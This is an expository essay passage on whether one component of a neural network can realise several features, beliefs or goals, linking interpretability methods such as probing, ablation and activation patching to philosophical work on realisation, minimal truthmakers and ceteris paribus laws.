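# Whether one part of a neural network can realise several features, beliefs or goals at once

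## Neurons, directions, circuits and the features attributed to them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. In much of this work, a researcher picks out part of a network and claims that it represents something, such as the colour blue, a curve in an image, or the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Often these parts do not match one to one with the things they seem to represent.

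A well-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To test whether these had some subtle shape in common, the researchers used feature visualisation, which alters an image step by step to increase a neuron's response. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shared shape.

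A neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and cars may represent two features, cats and cars (or three, if faces and legs count separately). It may instead represent a single odd feature, the property of being a cat or a car. Or it may represent no feature by itself and only contribute to the cat and car features, which belong to combinations of many neurons. Each answer follows from some definition of "feature" in current use. The same choice comes up with beliefs and goals, where it matters more, because anyone who removes the part of a model behind a dangerous goal would want to know what else that part was doing.

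### What a network consists of

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output is called the neuron's activation. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the network's input.

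For a given input, a layer of $d$ neurons yields $d$ activations. The list of them is the activation vector $h$, and one can picture it as a point in a space with $d$ axes, one per neuron: the activation space. A direction is a line through that space, which one specifies with a vector $\phi$ of length 1. How far the activation vector extends along the direction is a single number, the projection:

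$$\phi \cdot h = \phi_1 h_1 + \phi_2 h_2 + \dots + \phi_d h_d$$

If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, the vector (3, 4) extends 5 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 0 units along (0.8, −0.6). Each of these lengths is a weighted sum of the activations. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along its own axis. Every neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the same kind, so it can respond to any direction for which it has the right weights. This is the main reason researchers treat directions as parts of a network, just as they do neurons.

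Whether individual neurons matter as units of analysis depends on the layer. Where a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the neurons' axes matter to the computation. Most current language models are transformers, which also have a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. No operation in the residual stream treats any axis differently from other directions, so one could rotate the whole space and preserve the computation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Questions about what the residual stream represents therefore have to be about directions rather than individual axes.

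A subcircuit, which most papers call a "circuit", is a larger part made of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues traced one for cars in InceptionV1, in which a neuron's incoming weights make it respond to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Neurons, directions, sets of weights and subcircuits are all components, meaning parts to which someone may attribute a feature.

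Another subcircuit in the same network has one pathway that detects dog heads facing left and another that detects dog heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to both orientations. Like the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, this later neuron fires for two kinds of picture, but it represents a single feature, a dog head facing either way. Responding to two kinds of stimulus is therefore not enough to make a neuron represent two features, so something else must distinguish this neuron from 4e:55.

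### Three uses of "feature"

The word "feature" often means a property of the input. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gives the easy answer that a feature is a meaningful property that one can put into words and that the network encodes as a direction. By this definition, the neuron 4e:55 has several features: cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. But "being a cat or a car" is also a property. Some researchers define a feature as any function of the input, which makes the neuron's response a single feature, along with every other mixture one could construct. Olah finds this unsatisfactory because a car detector seems to track something important about the world, while a "car and cat detector" looks like an arbitrary mixture.

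The complaint is fair, but it assumes that we already know which properties are natural, and the obvious candidates are the ones humans recognise. Barez and colleagues avoid relying on these by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Under this definition, cat-or-car could be a single concept for some network, however odd it looks to us, and listing the pictures that activate the neuron can't rule this out.

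Olah also suggests defining features without reference to human concepts, as the things to which a network would ideally dedicate a neuron if it had enough neurons. Cars seem a good candidate in InceptionV1, since the car detector described above is in an earlier layer than 4e:55. In the layer right after that detector, the network spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This is at least some evidence that the network handles cars separately from cats at one stage, though it doesn't show what happens downstream of 4e:55.

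"Feature" can also mean a variable with which the network computes. Olah compares a network to a compiled program, with the weights as its instructions and the activations as the contents of its memory. An instruction such as `y = x + 5` cannot be understood without knowing what x and y stand for, which depends on how the program uses them. Reverse-engineering a program requires dividing its memory into variables and then working out what each one stands for, and reverse-engineering a network requires doing the same with its activations.

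On this use, the number of features depends on the operations that come after the neuron. If later layers combine the activation of 4e:55 with other neurons to recover "how much cat" and "how much car" separately, there are two variables, which share the neuron as a memory location. If nothing downstream ever distinguishes cats from cars, the network has one variable, cat-or-car, and we are tempted to count two only because we make the distinction ourselves. The same pictures could excite the neuron in both cases.

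*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a more formal version of the idea. One writes down an abstract causal model of the computation and matches its variables to parts of the network. The paper suggests that a part inherits its content from the causal role of the variable it matches. In its example, two low-level variables together represent whether two facial expressions are the same, so one content can need more than one component. Conversely, the cat-and-car neuron suggests that one component might have more than one content.

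In much recent work, though, a feature is an entry in a learned dictionary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this the dominant current usage. The dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list:

$$h \approx D z, \qquad \text{with most entries of } z \text{ equal to zero}$$

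Each column of the table $D$ is a direction in activation space, and each entry of $z$ is a coefficient giving the amount of the corresponding direction in the current activation vector. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls the columns "feature directions" and the coefficients "feature activations". There are typically many more entries in $z$ than neurons.

A neuron now corresponds to a row of the table and a feature to a column, so strictly speaking 4e:55 is not a feature. If someone trained a dictionary on its layer, the neuron's row would probably have large numbers in both a cat column and a car column, and we could say that the neuron takes part in both features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses feature splitting, in which the method produces more or fewer entries, finer or coarser, depending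 on the experimenter's choices. For example, one dictionary might have a single entry for cat faces where another has several. The number of features 4e:55 takes part in would then depend on the tool's settings, even though the network itself had not changed.

### Vehicle and content

Some of this disagreement is verbal. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the thing that represents, such as an ink mark on a map, a pattern of firing in a brain, or a direction in activation space. The content is what it represents, such as a church or a cat. Williams and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes within the same discussion. Curves and the Golden Gate Bridge are contents, while neurons and dictionary entries are vehicles. A variable involves both, since it has a location in memory and stands for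 something.

Whether one direction can be two features depends on what "feature" means. Barez and colleagues use the word for a vehicle, a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts, and causally affects, the presence or expression of a concept. If a feature is simply a direction, the idea that one direction could be two features is close to a contradiction in terms, but whether one vehicle can have two contents is a substantive question if "feature" refers to the content. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) keeps the terms apart by using "feature" for a pattern in the input, "feature vector" for the direction that encodes it, and "feature activation" for the number that measures how strongly the pattern is present. If we call the vehicle a "component" and the content a "feature", the cat-and-car neuron is one component to which people attribute two features, and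 the dispute is over whether both attributions are correct.

There is disagreement about what would make it correct to say that part of a network represents something. Williams and colleagues list several things that might fix the content of a vehicle (the part that does the representing): its relations to inputs, outputs and other vehicles, and the examples in the training data. If inputs fix content, there is a strong case that neuron 4e:55 represents both cats and cars. If content depends on how later layers use the neuron, we need facts about those layers to settle the question.

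Beliefs and goals also involve an attitude towards their content. Believing that the house is on fire and intending that it be on fire have the same content but involve different attitudes. So a component might be shared between two contents, or between two attitudes to the same content, and evidence for one kind of sharing needn't be evidence for the other.

### Four tools for testing an attribution

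Nearly all the experimental evidence on shared components comes from four techniques. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors to predict some property of the input. Training it amounts to finding the direction whose projection best separates inputs with the property from inputs without it. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

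The other three are interventions, in which the researcher changes something inside the network and watches the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes all three. Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its activation to zero. If a behaviour then disappears, the component was probably necessary for it on the inputs tested.

Activation patching needs two runs, one on a clean input and one on a corrupted input that lacks the relevant information. The researcher copies a component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour comes back. If $m$ is some measure of the behaviour, the share recovered is

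$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If a measure is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 after the patch, then $\rho = 0.75$, which would suggest that the component carries much of what the corrupted run lost.

Steering is the opposite of ablation. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector, $h + \alpha\phi$, and checks whether the behaviour appears. If it does, the direction was sufficient for the behaviour in that context.

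All three interventions act on the vehicle. Zeroing 4e:55 removes whatever it contributes to recognising both cats and cars at once, so the researcher has to test the two effects separately, on pictures of each. Barez and colleagues' definition of a polysemantic neuron (one that responds to several apparently unrelated things) requires that the neuron activate strongly for two distinct concepts, and that interventions on those activations influence the behaviour associated with both.

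### On different inputs, on one input, in one state

The claim that a component "represents two things at once" can mean any of three things, some harder to establish than others.

The weakest claim is that a component serves one feature on some inputs and another feature on others. For example, neuron 4e:55 responds to a photograph of a cat and to a separate photograph of a car. These responses are uncontroversial, but whether the neuron therefore serves two features depends on the questions of use raised above. There is no deep puzzle about how it could.

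A stronger claim is that a component carries both features on a single input, such as a photograph of a cat on the bonnet of a car. A whole activation vector can do this. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out one formal version of the view that networks encode information linearly, in which each concept has its own vector and the activation vector is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present. A single neuron is more limited because it outputs only one number. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a cat adds (2, 1) to the activation vector while a car adds (2, 3). A picture with both gives (4, 4), and a picture with no car but a cat twice as prominent gives (4, 2). The first neuron's activation is 4 in both cases, so telling whether there is a car requires the second neuron's activation as well.

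A component could represent two features on different inputs without being able to represent both at once. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* describes a hypothetical direction along which small activations mean that the network has detected a cat and larger ones mean that it has detected a dog. Because an activation can't be small and large at the same time, the direction can't represent a cat and a dog together under this code.

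The strongest claim is that a single state of a component is itself the representation of two features. The sum (4, 4) doesn't clearly qualify, since it splits into a cat part and a car part, and each part arguably represents only its own feature. A better test is a state with no such parts. If every fire engine in the training data is red and nothing else is, a single number inside the network might rise and fall with both properties. Zhao notes that when two features always occur together, no amount of training on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions, so a learned dictionary would probably have one entry for both. One later subcircuit might use the number to name the vehicle, and another might use it to name the colour.

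On a given input, the same activation could equally well be counted both as the network's representation of a fire engine and as its representation of red. It could also be counted as a single representation, of red fire engines, with two uses. Measuring the activation more finely won't settle which view is right, because the disagreement is about what it takes for a network to have a feature, a belief or a goal by being in a particular physical or computational state. Philosophers call the relation between the state and the feature, belief or goal "realisation".

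## What it means to realise a state, and what a minimal realiser is

The word "realise" came into the philosophy of mind from a comparison with computers. Wilson (2001), in *Two Views of Realization*, traces it to Hilary Putnam. In 1960, Putnam distinguished the logical description of a Turing machine (an idealised computer) from the physical states that realise the states in that description. The description is a table of states and transitions that very different devices could follow.

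Functionalism grew out of this idea. A functionalist identifies a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, and whatever plays that role realises the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses the example of pain. Injury causes pain, and pain causes the belief that one is in pain, the desire to be rid of it, and behaviour such as crying out. Any internal state with this pattern of causes and effects is pain, whatever the mechanism. In humans the mechanism might be the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres, and in an octopus it might be something else.

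There is a threat of circularity here, because roles involve other mental states. A desire for apple juice sends someone to the refrigerator only if they also believe that there is apple juice in it. The Ramsey–Lewis method deals with this by defining all the states together. In the version that Rupert (2008), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties*, sets out, the definition of a mental state $M$ is:

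$$x \text{ is in } M \iff \exists F_1 \dots \exists F_n\,[\,T(F_1, \dots, F_n, I_1, \dots, I_n, O_1, \dots, O_n) \;\&\; F_i x\,]$$

$T$ is the best theory of the mental states in question, with a variable $F$ in place of each mental term. The $I$s are its terms for inputs, such as injuries, and the $O$s are its terms for outputs, such as movements. In other words, $x$ is in $M$ if and only if there are properties that relate to each other, to the inputs and to the outputs as the theory describes, and $x$ has the one that stands in $M$'s place. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that this removes mental terms from the definition but leaves the terms for inputs and outputs.

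The formula doesn't require the $F$s to be different properties, so $F_1$ and $F_2$ could be a single property that fills two roles. But then anything in the first mental state would also be in the second. If the theory allows something to be in one state without the other, two different properties must fill the roles. Both could still be properties of the same component. A neuron might fill one role by being weakly active and another by being strongly active, much like the hypothetical direction that encodes a cat with small activations and a dog with large ones.

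Few real states will match a theory exactly, so functionalists also have to decide how close a match to require. Fischer Servi (2005), in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*, reports Jerry Fodor's answer that a realiser may fail to fit one law about the state, provided that it fits many others.

### Four notions, one thermostat

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it cools. When the room gets too cold, the strip closes an electrical contact, which switches on the boiler. Heating engineers describe the thermostat as "calling for heat". The role of this state is to be caused by cold and to switch on the boiler. At least four things could arguably count as its realiser.

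One possible definition counts anything that guarantees a state, which is to say any sufficient condition for it, as a realiser of that state. This is too broad, because the complete state of the house guarantees the thermostat's state but includes irrelevant details such as the wallpaper. If the thermostat works, a room temperature of 5 °C also guarantees the thermostat's state, but the cold is a cause of that state, not its realiser.

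Another candidate is the occupant of the role, the thing that has those causes and effects. Here it is the contact being closed, and in an electronic thermostat it would be the state of some transistor. The occupant is a state of a component rather than the component itself, because the same contact plays a different role when it is open.

But the occupant usually isn't sufficient. A thermostat's closed contact, for example, wouldn't call for heat if it were lying in a drawer. Sydney Shoemaker made this point about pain in 1981, noting that the firing of C-fibres has its usual effects only because other parts of the nervous system are active too. He therefore distinguished core from total realisers. In Wilson's formulation, a core realiser is a state of the part that we can most readily identify as playing a crucial causal role. A total realiser is a state of the whole system that contains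 the core and is metaphysically sufficient for the higher-level state, so nothing could have the total realiser without also having the higher-level state. The closed contact is the thermostat's core realiser, and a total realiser also includes the states of the strip, the wiring and the boiler's switch. Wilson excludes background conditions from the total realiser. The system needs these in order to function, but they are not states of the system, as with the power station that supplies the thermostat's electricity.

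This definition allows a total realiser to include parts the state doesn't need, such as a small lamp on the thermostat. A minimal realiser is a realiser from which all such parts have been removed, so no proper part of it would be enough to realise the state. The term isn't standard in the philosophy of mind, and its definition is modelled on that of a minimal truthmaker in metaphysics. A minimal realiser must be sufficient for the state, whereas a core realiser is the most conspicuous part of what is sufficient and need not be sufficient by itself.

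The same distinctions apply to a neural network. Suppose that a network of four neurons has two inputs, the amount of smoke in a room, $s$, and the amount of daylight, $l$, each between 0 and 1:

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2s - 1), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(l), \qquad a_3 = a_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a_1 - 1)$$

Neuron 2 lowers a blind, neuron 3 starts a siren, and neuron 4 closes a vent, each whenever its activation is above zero. In thick smoke, $s = 1$, so neurons 1, 3 and 4 all have an activation of 1. Let "registering smoke" be the state that smoke causes and that both starts the siren and closes the vent.

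The state of the whole network, including the daylight neuron, is sufficient for registering smoke and is a total realiser. Neuron 1's activity occupies the role, since neuron 3 affects only the siren and neuron 4 only the vent. Neuron 1's activity is also the core realiser, but it would have no effect without the connections to neurons 3 and 4. The minimal realiser consists of neurons 1, 3 and 4 in their active states, with the connections between them. If any of these three neurons is removed, the siren or the vent fails, whereas removing neuron 2 affects only the blind.

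### Wilson's argument

Philosophers have usually expected a realiser both to suffice for the state and to constitute it. Wilson formulates the second expectation as the thesis that a realiser consists entirely of intrinsic physical states of the individual that has the state. He argues that typically no single candidate meets both expectations.

Small candidate realisers don't guarantee the state they are supposed to realise. Suppose someone has a blood pressure of 120/80, and the most obvious explanation is clogged arteries and a strong heart. These don't guarantee that blood pressure, which also depends on the rest of the circulatory system. Even the state of the whole circulatory system isn't quite enough, because the system needs background conditions, such as oxygen in the air, to function.

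One can try to fix this by including more in the realiser, but for many properties the extra part lies outside the individual. Wilson's clearest example is biological fitness, which combines an organism's probability of surviving with its expected number of offspring. Physically identical organisms can differ in fitness because they live in different environments. An organism suffices for a given fitness only together with something like its niche, which is not part of the organism. Wilson calls this a wide realisation and argues that beliefs have one too, given the widely held view that what a person believes depends partly on their surroundings. He thinks pain, however, probably has a total realiser inside the body.

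The four-neuron network has the same problem. If someone replaced the smoke sensor with a steam sensor, the network could go through exactly the same activations without registering smoke. Nothing inside the network is sufficient for registering smoke, unless we describe that state only as registering a high value on the first input.

A defender of the standard view could reply that the sensor, the niche and so on are just background conditions, and that the realiser is still inside the individual. Wilson answers that if anything can count as background, then a single neuron's firing could totally realise pain, anxiety or the belief that trees are green, given the right background in each case. Wilson takes this to be absurd, and I think most interpretability researchers would agree. The argument matters for anyone who attributes several features to one neuron.

 

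If enough of the network could be treated as background, any neuron would count as realising anything, so the cat-and-car neuron would trivially realise two features.

Wilson's remedy is to insist that systems are real things with their own boundaries. Physiologists discovered what belongs to the digestive system rather than deciding it, and he expects the same of cognitive systems. This is plausible for organs but less clear for trained networks. They have layers and neurons, but often nothing clearly separates the system for registering smoke from the rest of the network. Researchers tend to find a subcircuit by looking for whatever produces a certain behaviour, so they can't always use an independently known boundary to determine what realises that behaviour.

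### Why minimality is wanted

Including too much in a realiser causes the opposite problem. On the Ramsey–Lewis method, as Wilson describes it, the total realiser of a mental state is its core realiser plus whatever realises the entire theory. The total realisers of two of a person's beliefs would then differ only in their cores. And if a realiser only has to be sufficient for a state, the complete state of a brain realises every belief, fear and goal in it, and the complete state of a network realises every feature that anyone could correctly attribute to the network. The claim that one thing realises many states would then be true of every brain and network, and we could learn nothing from it about how any of them works.

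Metaphysicians have dealt with a very similar problem. A truthmaker is whatever part of reality makes a proposition true. The whole world makes every truth true (or every truth that has a truthmaker), which is why David Armstrong called it the least discerning truthmaker. His alternative was the minimal truthmaker, which O'Conaill and Tahko (2015) define in *Minimal Truthmakers*: $T$ is a minimal truthmaker for $p$ if $T$ fully makes $p$ true and no proper part of $T$ does. *An argument against commensurate truthmakers* presents a "minimal sufficer" as a middle way between two unsatisfactory extremes, the view that every part of the world that suffices for a truth is a truthmaker for it and the view that only the entire world is.

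O'Conaill and Tahko argue for minimality on the grounds that it makes explanations precise. The overall physical state of a red ball makes it true both that the ball is red and that it is round, so citing that state doesn't explain what makes it true that the ball is red, as opposed to round. For that, we have to cite the colour. O'Conaill and Tahko call one truthmaker more discerning than another if it makes fewer other propositions true, and argue that the minimal truthmakers are the most discerning.

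Jonathan Schaffer denies that we need any truthmaker smaller than the world. He argues that if a proposition is true in one possible world and false in another, the difference between the worlds accounts for the difference in truth. O'Conaill and Tahko reply that the worlds might differ in any number of ways, and that an explanation should pick out the relevant ones. Fisher, in *Priority Monism, Partiality, and Minimal Truthmakers*, objects that Schaffer's view leaves out partial truthmakers, and so loses the close connection between a truth and what makes it true. Both replies apply well to networks. An interpretability researcher who compares a run with smoke and a run without it already knows that the network's overall state differs, and wants to know which differences matter.

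The parallel isn't perfect, because a truthmaker needn't cause anything, whereas a realiser has to fill a causal role. Trimming a realiser therefore has to preserve its causes and effects. (Work on circuits uses a related test, which asks whether a proposed circuit contains anything it could do without.)

We learn more about sharing by comparing minimal realisers. Suppose we split registering smoke into two states, both caused by smoke: "alarm", which starts the siren, and "containment", which closes the vent. The minimal realiser of alarm is neurons 1 and 3 with their connection, and that of containment is neurons 1 and 4. The two states share neuron 1, and arguably a core realiser, but have different minimal realisers. Neurons 1, 3 and 4 together are the minimal realiser of the two states combined. This doesn't settle whether they thereby realise each state, though they would on a principle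 that Fischer Servi attributes to Peter Mott.

By contrast, Shoemaker's later theory of realisation implies that neuron 1 realises both alarm and containment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supervenience, on this theory, roughly, one property realises another if its possible effects include all the other's effects and its possible causes are all among the other's causes. Given the network's connections, neuron 1's activity can both start the siren and close the vent, so its effects include those of alarm and those of containment. People who disagree about whether neuron 1 realises both states or is only part of what realises them might still agree about every activation and weight.

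### Several minimal realisers, or none

A state can have more than one minimal realiser. O'Conaill and Tahko give the example of a fridge with several bottles of beer in it. Any one of the bottles is enough to make it true that the fridge contains a bottle of beer, so this truth has at least one minimal truthmaker for each bottle. For a similar case in the network, suppose that neuron 2 stops responding to daylight and becomes a copy of neuron 1, with the same connections to neurons 3 and 4:

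$$a_1 = a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2s - 1), \qquad a_3 = a_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a_1 + 2a_2 - 1)$$

In thick smoke, neurons 3 and 4 now have an activation of 3. If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero, their activations drop to 1, and the siren still sounds. The same happens if the researcher sets only neuron 2 to zero. The siren stops only when neurons 1 and 2 are both at zero. Neurons 1, 3 and 4 are one minimal realiser of registering smoke, and neurons 2, 3 and 4 are another. Terence Horgan suggested that something like this might be possible in people, with a mental state having radically different realisers even in one individual, given the structure of the nervous system at a single moment.

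Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component, so it can mislead researchers when components are redundant. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on supervenience distinguishes depending on something from obtaining in virtue of it. For example, something exists in virtue of your existing, but something would still exist without you. Similarly, the siren sounds partly in virtue of neuron 1's activity but doesn't depend on it. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither copy was involved.

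If a small change to the weights makes neurons 3 and 4 compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$, their activation in thick smoke is 1, and zeroing either neuron 1 or neuron 2 reduces it to 0. There is now only one minimal realiser, and it contains all four neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 have the same activations as before, so the number of minimal realisers depends on what later neurons do with those activations.

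Some states may have no minimal realiser. O'Conaill and Tahko's example is the proposition that there are infinitely many electrons. If it is true, all the electrons together make it true, but so does every second electron, and every fourth, and so on without end. This can't happen with sets of neurons, since a network has only finitely many. If all of them together suffice for a state, some set of them suffices and contains no smaller set that does. (Removing neurons one at a time might not find it, as two neurons with opposite effects could cancel out, so that removing either causes a failure but removing both doesn't.)

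A state can have no minimal realiser if part of an activation counts as part of the realiser. In the original network, the siren sounds whenever neuron 1's activation is above 0.5. Activations of 1, 0.6 and 0.501 are all enough, and because there is no smallest number above 0.5, one can always take a little more away and still have enough. A real computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it would have a smallest sufficient value, but that value would reflect the number format and not anything about registering smoke.

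A more radical doubt is that physical states might not suffice for mental ones. Rupert holds that a mental property restricts which physical properties can accompany it, but that none of those physical properties guarantees it. He argues that a rising arm is sometimes an attempt to get attention, but that an identical movement in identical physical surroundings sometimes involves no psychological property. He accepts that the physical properties are therefore not realisers. If he is right, beliefs and goals have no minimal realisers to find. The same claim is hard to believe of thermostats, because it is unclear what could be missing once the contact, the wiring and the boiler are in order, but beliefs may be different.

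O'Conaill and Tahko think the concept would be useful even if nothing fitted it, because it would serve as a limit against which we could rank explanations by precision. For example, "neurons 1, 3 and 4" is a better answer than "the whole network" to the question of what registers smoke, even if no answer is perfectly minimal.

Where minimal realisers exist, what they are depends on what counts as a part. Armstrong noticed that some candidates for truthmakers have constituents that aren't parts in the ordinary sense, and O'Conaill and Tahko respond that one can either broaden the notion of a part or add a separate clause for constituents. For networks, the choice affects whether two features share a realiser. Suppose two neurons' activations carry one feature along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another along (0.8, −0.6), and later neurons read both directions. If the parts of a layer are its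 neurons, both features need both neurons, so their minimal realisers are the same within that layer. If directions also count as parts, each feature has its own minimal realiser there.

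## Whether what realises two states together realises each of them

Neurons 1, 3 and 4 of the smoke-detecting network realise alarm and containment together, but it is still open whether they also realise alarm, which doesn't need neuron 4. An argument that Peter Mott published in 1992 depends on the answer being yes. He was joining a dispute between Stephen Schiffer and Jerry Fodor over whether generalisations such as "thirsty people drink" can be true when they have so many exceptions.

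### Laws with exceptions

One of Schiffer's examples is the claim that if a person wants something, she will take steps to get it. This is false as it stands, because she might want something else more, or have a stroke. The usual remedy is to add "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*), which gives a ceteris paribus law, $\mathrm{cp}(A \to B)$, where $A$ is a mental state and $B$ is a kind of behaviour. The danger is that the law then means only that people pursue what they want unless they don't.

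Schiffer (1991), in *Ceteris paribus laws*, denied that there are any true psychological laws of this kind. Part of the reason, according to Earman and Roberts (1999) in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, is that nobody could complete the list of exceptions in psychological terms, because many physical conditions in the brain could stop someone from acting on a desire without corresponding to any mental state a psychologist would recognise. According to Kowalenko (2003) in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, Schiffer concluded that the sentences used to state such laws have a gap in them, $\mathrm{cp}(A \;\&\; \dots \to B)$, and so don't express anything that could be true or false.

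Fodor replied in the same issue of the journal *Mind*. He agreed that psychologists couldn't fill the gap in their own vocabulary, but thought that a lower-level science such as neurology could. Suppose $R$ is a realiser of thirst, perhaps a pattern of activity in some part of the brain. $R$ alone doesn't guarantee drinking, but it might do so together with further conditions, such as a glass within reach and a working arm. Fodor called such a further condition a completer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives his definition, on which $C$ is a completer for realiser $R$ and behaviour $B$ if and only if:

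- $R$ and $C$ together are strictly sufficient for $B$;
- $R$ alone is not strictly sufficient for $B$;
- $C$ alone is not strictly sufficient for $B$.

The last clause excludes, for example, a machine that forces people to drink, because it would work on people who weren't thirsty. (Taken literally, the middle clause implies that a realiser that guarantees the behaviour by itself has no completer. Earman and Roberts leave that clause out.)

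This suggests a truth condition for psychological laws, which we can call the completer condition:

$$\mathrm{cp}(A \to B) \text{ is true} \iff \text{every realiser } R \text{ of } A \text{ has a completer } C \text{ for } B$$

Schiffer considered and rejected this proposal. If mental states are functional states, very different physical mechanisms can realise the same one, and it would be surprising if they all had completers. As Kowalenko explains, Schiffer also required a completer to "cohere" with the realiser, meaning that the two must be able to cause the behaviour jointly. Two electrically charged bodies can jointly cause a spark, but a charge and phlogiston (a substance that doesn't exist) can't jointly cause anything. If one possible realiser of thirst had no completer for drinking, the law that thirsty people drink would be false, even if it held for all the others.

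Fodor accepted the objection and changed the condition. He distinguished two kinds of exception. A thirsty person with a broken arm is a mere exception to the law about drinking, because their brain state has a completer that happens to be missing. But suppose an injury has left someone with a brain state that makes them ask for water and think about water, but that could never cause them to drink. They would be an absolute exception, since there is no completer to be had. Fodor wanted to be able to say that this person is thirsty and that the law is still true. His revised condition refers to the network of $A$, which is the set of laws that have $A$ as their antecedent:

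$$\mathrm{cp}(A \to B) \text{ is true} \iff \text{every realiser } R \text{ of } A \text{ has a completer for } B, \text{ or has completers for many other laws in the network of } A$$

A brain state that had no completers for most of the laws about thirst wouldn't realise thirst at all, so it wouldn't be an acceptable exception.

### Thirst and salt

Mott's counterexample to the network condition is the supposed law that, other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt. Probably no realiser of thirst has a completer for eating salt. But the second half of the condition requires only that each realiser have completers for plenty of genuine laws about thirst, and each does. The salt law therefore comes out true, as would almost any other statement about what thirsty people do, including that they avoid water.

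Fischer Servi lists several critics who agree that the condition is too weak, among them Warfield (1993), in *Folk psychological ceteris paribus laws?*. To repair it, Arnold Silverberg proposed in 1996 that a realiser of $A$ may lack a completer for $B$ only if it has completers for sufficiently many other laws and sufficiently many other realisers of $A$ have completers for $B$. Earman and Roberts think that this deals with the salt law, since very few realisers of thirst, if any, would have completers for it. But they share Silverberg's own worry that "sufficiently many" is about as vague as "other things being equal". Warfield had a similar complaint about Fodor's "many". Fischer Servi is less troubled by the vagueness, and thinks it unreasonable to demand more precision from functional psychology than its practitioners are used to.

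She also thinks the counterexample fails, because Fodor's condition is supposed to apply only to statements that already belong to a network of laws, and nobody would have put the salt statement in one. This protects Fodor, but it means that although we can use the condition to judge when a law is true despite its exceptions, we need some other way to tell which statements are candidates. Fodor saw the threat of circularity and, as Kowalenko describes, tried to build the networks in stages. At the first stage, a law may have absolute exceptions if it belongs to a network of strict (exceptionless) laws and its realisers have completers for most or all of those laws. Laws that qualify can then join the network and help others to qualify. If there are no strict laws, Fodor would start with laws that have only mere exceptions.

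### Mott's three principles

Mott challenged the assumption that psychological laws are about functional states and are true because of lower-level laws about whatever realises those states. Schiffer and Fodor both made this assumption, at least for the sake of argument. Mott didn't deny that there are psychological laws. According to Fischer Servi, whose report is the source for this account of his argument, he held that anyone who makes the assumption is committed to three principles. The names of the principles are added here.

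- **Override:** if $\mathrm{cp}(A \to B)$ is true, there is a further mental state $D$ such that $\mathrm{cp}(A \;\&\; D \to \text{not-}B)$ is true.
- **Exclusion:** if $\mathrm{cp}(A \to B)$ is true, then $\mathrm{cp}(A \to \text{not-}B)$ is false.
- **The conjunct principle:** if $R$ is a realiser of $A \;\&\; D$, then $R$ is a realiser of $D$.

For example, let $A$ be thirst, $B$ drinking from the glass on the table, and $D$ the belief that the glass contains poison. Other things being equal, thirsty people drink from the glass, but not if they believe it contains poison.

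Fischer Servi reports that Mott used elementary logic to show that the completer condition is contradictory and the network condition practically vacuous. She doesn't set out his steps, but the three principles are enough to produce a contradiction from the completer condition. The following derivation is a reconstruction and may differ from Mott's own:

1. Suppose that $\mathrm{cp}(A \to B)$ is true.
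2. By override, there is a state $D$ such that $\mathrm{cp}(A \;\&\; D \to \text{not-}B)$ is true.
3. Let $R$ be any realiser of $A \;\&\; D$. By the conjunct principle, $R$ is also a realiser of $A$. (The principle mentions only $D$, but the order of the two states is arbitrary.)
4. By line 1 and the completer condition, every realiser of $A$ has a completer for $B$. So $R$ has one.
5. Since $R$ could be any realiser of $A \;\&\; D$, all of them have completers for $B$. By the completer condition, $\mathrm{cp}(A \;\&\; D \to B)$ is true.
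6. By exclusion, $\mathrm{cp}(A \;\&\; D \to \text{not-}B)$ is false, which contradicts line 2.

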